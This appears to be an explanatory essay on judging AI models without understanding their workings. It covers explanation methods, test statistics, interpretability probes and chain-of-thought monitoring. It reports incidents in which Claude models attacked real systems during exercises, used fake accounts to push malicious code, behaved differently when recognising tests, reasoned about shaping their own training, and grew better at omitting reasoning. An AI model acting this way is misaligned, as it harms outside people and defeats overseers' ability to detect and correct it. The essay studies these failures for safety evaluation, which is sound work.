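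*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that, for some models, no method of sharing credit among the inputs can always point people towards a change that helps them and also give similar explanations to similar people. Suppose a bank approves loans of up to 10,000 dollars for small projects and of at least 20,000 for large ones, but nothing in between, and applicants can change the amount they request by at most 5,000. Someone who asks for 14,900 can get a loan only by asking for less, and someone who asks for 15,100 only by asking for more. To give similar applicants similar advice, the method must shift gradually from "less" to "more", so at some point it must recommend no change to someone the bank will refuse.

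### When an explanation is decisive

Despite these limits, an explanation can be decisive evidence against a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell whether posts in online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94 percent of the test posts correctly. But LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". This word appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. Anyone who knows what Christianity and atheism are can see that the word is a bad reason to classify a post as being about atheism.

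On web pages from elsewhere, the program was right only 57.3 percent of the time. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the original test (88.6 percent) but higher on the web pages (69 percent). Testing on new material would therefore also have exposed the failure, but the explanation showed what to remove.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that methods like LIME and SHAP can also help people check whether decisions are morally acceptable. He is responding to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who had denied that such analyses could let researchers do this, even in theory. Peters seems to be right about explanations that reveal a forbidden consideration. If an explanation shows that an applicant's religion lowered her score, people can conclude that the bank should stop using the model without knowing its error rate.

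This requires a consideration that is forbidden, not just one that looks suspicious. In the earlier example of Dave, a system used his ethnicity to recommend the treatment that was right for him. Most people would take a very different view of a bank that used ethnicity to refuse a loan. In both cases the explanation is that ethnicity influenced the decision, so the verdict has to come from a moral or legal rule about the decision.

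The explanation also has to be true, and SHAP can attribute part of a model's output to a fact the model ignores. Suppose a model uses the length of an applicant's credit history but not her age. Older people tend to have longer histories, so learning her age changes the output one would expect. Under Lundberg and Lee's exact definition, SHAP may therefore attribute part of the output to her age. A common approximation avoids this by treating the facts as independent, but it may then test the model on impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

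Robbins doubted that anyone can tell whether a post hoc explanation is accurate, but the bank can test this one by changing the applicant's recorded religion and running the model again, as it could with her address. If her score rises, the explanation was useful because it helped the bank choose which input to test.

It is much harder to clear a model this way. If LIME reports only the ten most influential facts, the applicant's religion could be the eleventh. SHAP could give religion no credit even though changing it would change the result. In the hospital case, the algorithm did not use race, and saying so would have reassured people even though it was passing over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected.

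## Whether testing from outside can find what is wrong with a model

It is also hard to show that nothing is wrong with a model by testing it from outside. A bank can find discrimination in its lending results, as Krishnan argued, because it knows which groups to compare. Its loan model also does only one job, and next month's applications will probably look much like last month's. A general-purpose model might draft a contract and then repair a hospital's software. If it works as an *agent*, carrying out long tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser, nobody can list all the situations it will encounter. The view that results are enough assumes that tests show how such a system will behave.

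The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, calls testing whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what it can do. One success is enough to show that a model can break into a computer, but a model that refuses in every test may still do it later.

### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and the model passes them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that the tests leave open at the usual 95 percent confidence, we set that chance to 5 percent:

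(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1 percent

The true failure rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show this. If people use the model 100 million times a day, a rate of 0.1 percent means 100,000 failures a day. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need to run about 300 million tests without a failure.

Tests are also seldom fully independent. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times in each of 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, and the model never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. If those 300 runs were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate in such exercises would be about 1 percent. But if all three runs of an exercise always end the same way, the 300 runs amount to only 100 independent tests, and the limit is about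 3 percent.

The calculation also assumes that people will use the model in situations like the tests. A model that very rarely fails overall can still fail most of the time in one unusual situation. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents, involving seven runs.

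Seven runs in 481 million is weak evidence of safety, because hardly any of the other transcripts gave a model the same opportunity. When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real. In the system card for Mythos 5, the developer's report on its tests of the model, Anthropic had called the alignment risk low. (*Alignment* means that a model reliably acts as its developers intend.) Anthropic later admitted that its testing before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe.

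### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug, an AI model may be able to behave differently because it is being tested. In AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. A later version, Mythos 5.1, did so in one run out of 300. This drop may not reflect a real improvement, because the newer Claude models also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 had raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs.

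Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are just better at noticing tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Anthropic has some evidence of real improvement. Models given more alignment training showed less biased reasoning on a test kept out of that training, though a model might recognise that test too.

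Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully in about 30 percent of runs in Anthropic's own simulation, compared with 0.3 percent in AISI's exercises. The two tests counted different actions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a hundredfold difference between two serious tests of the same model is a reason not to use either figure as a forecast.

A test can give misleading results if the model recognises it. The model may behave better than it would in real use because it suspects its conduct is being tested, or worse because it thinks nothing around it is real and no one can be harmed. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

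Suppose a model recognises 95 percent of the developer's 3,000 tests as tests, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 150 tests then provide evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to about 2 percent, or 2 million failures a day. If the model recognises every test, running more of the same kind won't help. The developer can't correct the figure without knowing how many tests the model recognised, and the model's answers may not show this.

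### Evidence from inside the network

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research into what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how they produce its outputs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues for this research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He says training could give a model an unintended tendency to deceive people, which would be hard to detect from outside because a deceptive model would tend to conceal it. Amodei also thinks that not understanding how models work keeps AI out of some high-stakes uses, since developers can't set firm limits on how it might behave.

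One simple tool is a *probe*. Researchers record a network's internal activity while it processes examples with and without a certain property. They look for a formula, often just a weighted sum, that separates the two groups, and apply it to new cases. A probe could estimate whether a model is treating its situation as a test even if the model writes nothing about tests. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring technique" that works.

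Developers have begun to use internal evidence to check test results. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, by Yalvaçer, describes how Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos Preview for signs that it had recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic then suppressed those signs and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. If a model behaves worse after this, its good results may have depended on recognising the test. Ordinary tests from outside can't show this as directly.

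This doesn't require understanding the whole model. A probe for test awareness measures one property and leaves nearly everything else about the network unexplained. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explains that his team no longer aims for a complete understanding of models and instead does work it can check on existing ones. He cites Anthropic's research on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where a simple way of altering the model's internal activity worked better than complex methods.

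Nanda also doubts that looking inside will be enough. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) argues that current research is unlikely to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. Interpretability methods make errors, and researchers have no independent record of what a model was "really" thinking to check the results against. It is especially hard to prove that a model is *not* deceptive, because a probe that finds no lies may have missed a kind of lie that was absent from its training examples.

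But Nanda thinks outside tests have a similar weakness, because a sufficiently intelligent system could get around them. He therefore recommends using both outside tests and internal checks as layers of defence. How much the second layer adds depends on whether the two fail for different reasons. Suppose outside tests miss 10 percent of dangerous models and internal checks miss 20 percent. If their mistakes are independent, only 2 percent will get past both. But if every model that fools the outside tests also fools the internal checks, 10 percent will get past both, the same as with outside tests alone.

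Internal evidence may also be harder to use in public. One commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubted that evidence other than behaviour would convince people that a model is deceptive. A regulator that wants to ban a product could more easily show a court a record of an attack than explain why a pattern of numbers inside the model means that it might attack someone.

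Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents shows what internal evidence can currently add. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site from which programmers install packages, while repeatedly writing that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic used a second program to describe the model's internal activity in sentences. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19 percent), the program's descriptions included a sign that the environment was real. The model's actions and written reasoning at those points did not show this doubt.

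Anthropic treats this result as inconclusive because the second program can make things up. It writes that, of all its methods, "we trust CoT and follow-up answers the most". CoT (chain of thought) is the reasoning a model writes down as it works. So even a developer that can inspect every number in its model relied mainly on what the model wrote, partly because researchers have more experience interpreting text.

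### Reasoning that the answer doesn't show

A chain of thought is an output, so reading it is not the same as following the network's calculation. But the model writes it before it answers or acts, unlike an explanation that someone requests afterwards. Reading it can lead people to questions they would not think of from the answer alone.

Training rewards some answers and adjusts the model to give more like them. Suppose a model in training believes one answer is right but can tell that the training rewards another. It writes that giving the rewarded answer would protect its honesty from the training. This makes some sense, because if an honest answer earned a low reward, training could make the model less honest. The model then seems to dismiss the idea, but gives the rewarded answer anyway.

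Someone who saw only the answer would have no reason to ask why the model gave it. The model might have decided that the expected answer was right after all, or it might have been trying to influence its own training. The second possibility matters even if the model wanted to protect something good, because a model with a bad goal could protect that goal in the same way, making it harder for developers to correct the model through training.

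The written reasoning doesn't show whether a thought that the model dismissed affected its answer. Testers could find out by removing the thought from the text, letting the model continue many times, and checking whether it gives the expected answer less often. The written reasoning would still be useful because it suggests what to test.

OpenAI found that one of its internal models sometimes reasoned about training and how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it then avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, but in others it went ahead anyway. So knowing that a model has had such thoughts is not enough to predict what it will do.

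### Replaying an attack with the facts changed

In another case, researchers learned a good deal about the causes of a model's behavior without looking inside it. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 an exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were turned off. It attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

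Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs. Outside testing therefore showed that something was wrong, but it was less clear what. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer it attacked as a "persona", as if he were a character in the exercise. If it attacked him only because of that mistake, developers could prevent such attacks by giving it better information, but that wouldn't help if it would have attacked him anyway.

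Järviniemi and colleagues investigated this in four steps:

1. They took the summary of its work that the model would have relied on just before it submitted the malicious code.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue from the altered summary, with another program simulating the results of its actions so that it couldn't affect anyone.
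4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise permitted it.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not permitted. But it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A simple mistake about the maintainer therefore can't fully explain the behaviour, because correcting the mistake didn't stop the attacks.

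The method resembles resubmitting a loan application with a different address. The replays also show that a model's answers can be a poor guide to its actions. A developer that had only asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack was acceptable would have received a reassuring answer.

The researchers still needed the model's written reasoning to form their hypotheses, and call it "crucial" to understanding the incident at all. They also examined its arguments that the maintainer was not real. In one, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of the kind used by AI coding assistants. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is no evidence either way. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue its task.

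The researchers suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task. Replays can't establish this, and the researchers lacked the information about Mythos 5's training needed to test it. The replays also took place in simulations, and the altered summaries came after the model had spent hours working towards the attack.

Anthropic found in its separate investigation that this earlier work can affect a model. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when a reminder of which systems were part of the exercise came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns came in between. This is useful to anyone who uses the model, because it suggests that an instruction at the start of a long task may not be enough. Discovering the effect did not require knowing how the network produces it.

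The investigation also changed how Anthropic judged its own incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were simulated. After replaying the transcripts and examining the models' internal activity, it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. The damage was the same on either account, but cutting off internet access would be enough only if the exercise was at fault, because a reckless model could cause harm elsewhere.

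### Why visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

These investigations depended on models writing down much of what influenced them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a new opportunity for AI safety, because people or other programs can check the reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warned that the opportunity was fragile and that developers' decisions could destroy it.

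*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways that reading a model's reasoning can fail. The text may leave out what matters, it may be too hard to understand, or it may be clear and still lead the reader to the wrong conclusion. Anthropic found an example of the third when it tested a new monitoring program on its own incidents. The program would have missed Mythos 5's attack because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. Other monitors, which can block a model's actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

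Omission may be the most serious of these problems, because even a better reader can't recover what the reasoning leaves out. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had difficulty controlling what their reasoning showed. But by December, AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, and are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to. These tests don't measure how often models leave things out without being told.

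OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that improvements in the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and some design changes made models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Later training through rewards and training on text written by other models could make them better at controlling what they write. These abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, since a model that can hide its reasoning may not do so. But Wang and colleagues expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

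The decline may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, models' reasoning became more informative when they were trained for it, though it is unclear how well the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish regular measurements so that outsiders can follow the trend. It quotes Google DeepMind's statement that its model Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning is still legible and informative.

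### Whether to refuse, limit or test more

When nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its workings, someone who has to decide whether to deploy it can start from a rough estimate:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average harm per failure

Testing gives an upper limit on the failure rate, and restricting what the model may do reduces the harm per failure. Refusing to deploy the model reduces the number of uses to zero but gives up the benefits. Not knowing how the model works can be a reason for any of these responses, depending on which part of the estimate of harm is uncertain.

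More testing makes sense when the remaining doubt is about ordinary failures in situations that testers can reproduce. Suppose a bank wants a model to draft 10,000 letters a day, which employees check before sending. After 3,000 clean tests on typical letters, the bank could expect at most about 10 bad drafts a day, and employees would probably catch most of them. If 10 is too many, 30,000 clean tests would lower the limit to about one. But if the bank suspects that the model recognises tests, it needs different evidence, such as a trial on real letters that it doesn't send, or a probe for test awareness.

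**Limiting the model** is better when a failure could be serious but people can restrict its consequences. A cap on an agent's spending, for example, limits the loss whether the cause is a misunderstanding, a hacker or a bad goal. The bank still has to test the cap, because limits can fail. Anthropic's exercises were supposed to have no internet connection, but they had one. Testing the cap is easier than testing the agent, because engineers understand how a cap works. AISI similarly wants test environments in which a model can't cause harm even if it tries.

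Monitoring can also limit harm if someone can act on a warning in time. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes checking a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. All three get harder if the model's written reasoning becomes less informative. A company that gave an agent wide permissions because it could read the agent's reasoning should then reduce those permissions or find another way to check the agent. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in AI capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

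Refusing to deploy the model is justified when one failure could be catastrophic, restricting the model would make it useless, and no feasible amount of testing could show that failures are rare enough. An agent with full control of a national power grid might be such a case. If it made 1,000 decisions a day, 3,000 clean tests could not rule out about one failure a day, even if the tests were perfectly realistic. Amodei's argument for looking inside is strongest here, because a good theory of the model could cover situations that no one has tested. Nanda's doubts also apply, since a probe that finds nothing wrong would not be enough to justify handing over the grid.

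Human operators also make mistakes. If they make a dangerous one in every hundred decisions, a model that makes fewer than one in every thousand could make the grid safer. A fair comparison would have to test the model in the rare emergencies when operators are most needed. It would also have to account for the chance that every copy of the model makes the same mistake at once, while human operators might make different ones. Until someone has that evidence, the grid company could let the model give advice and leave human operators in control.
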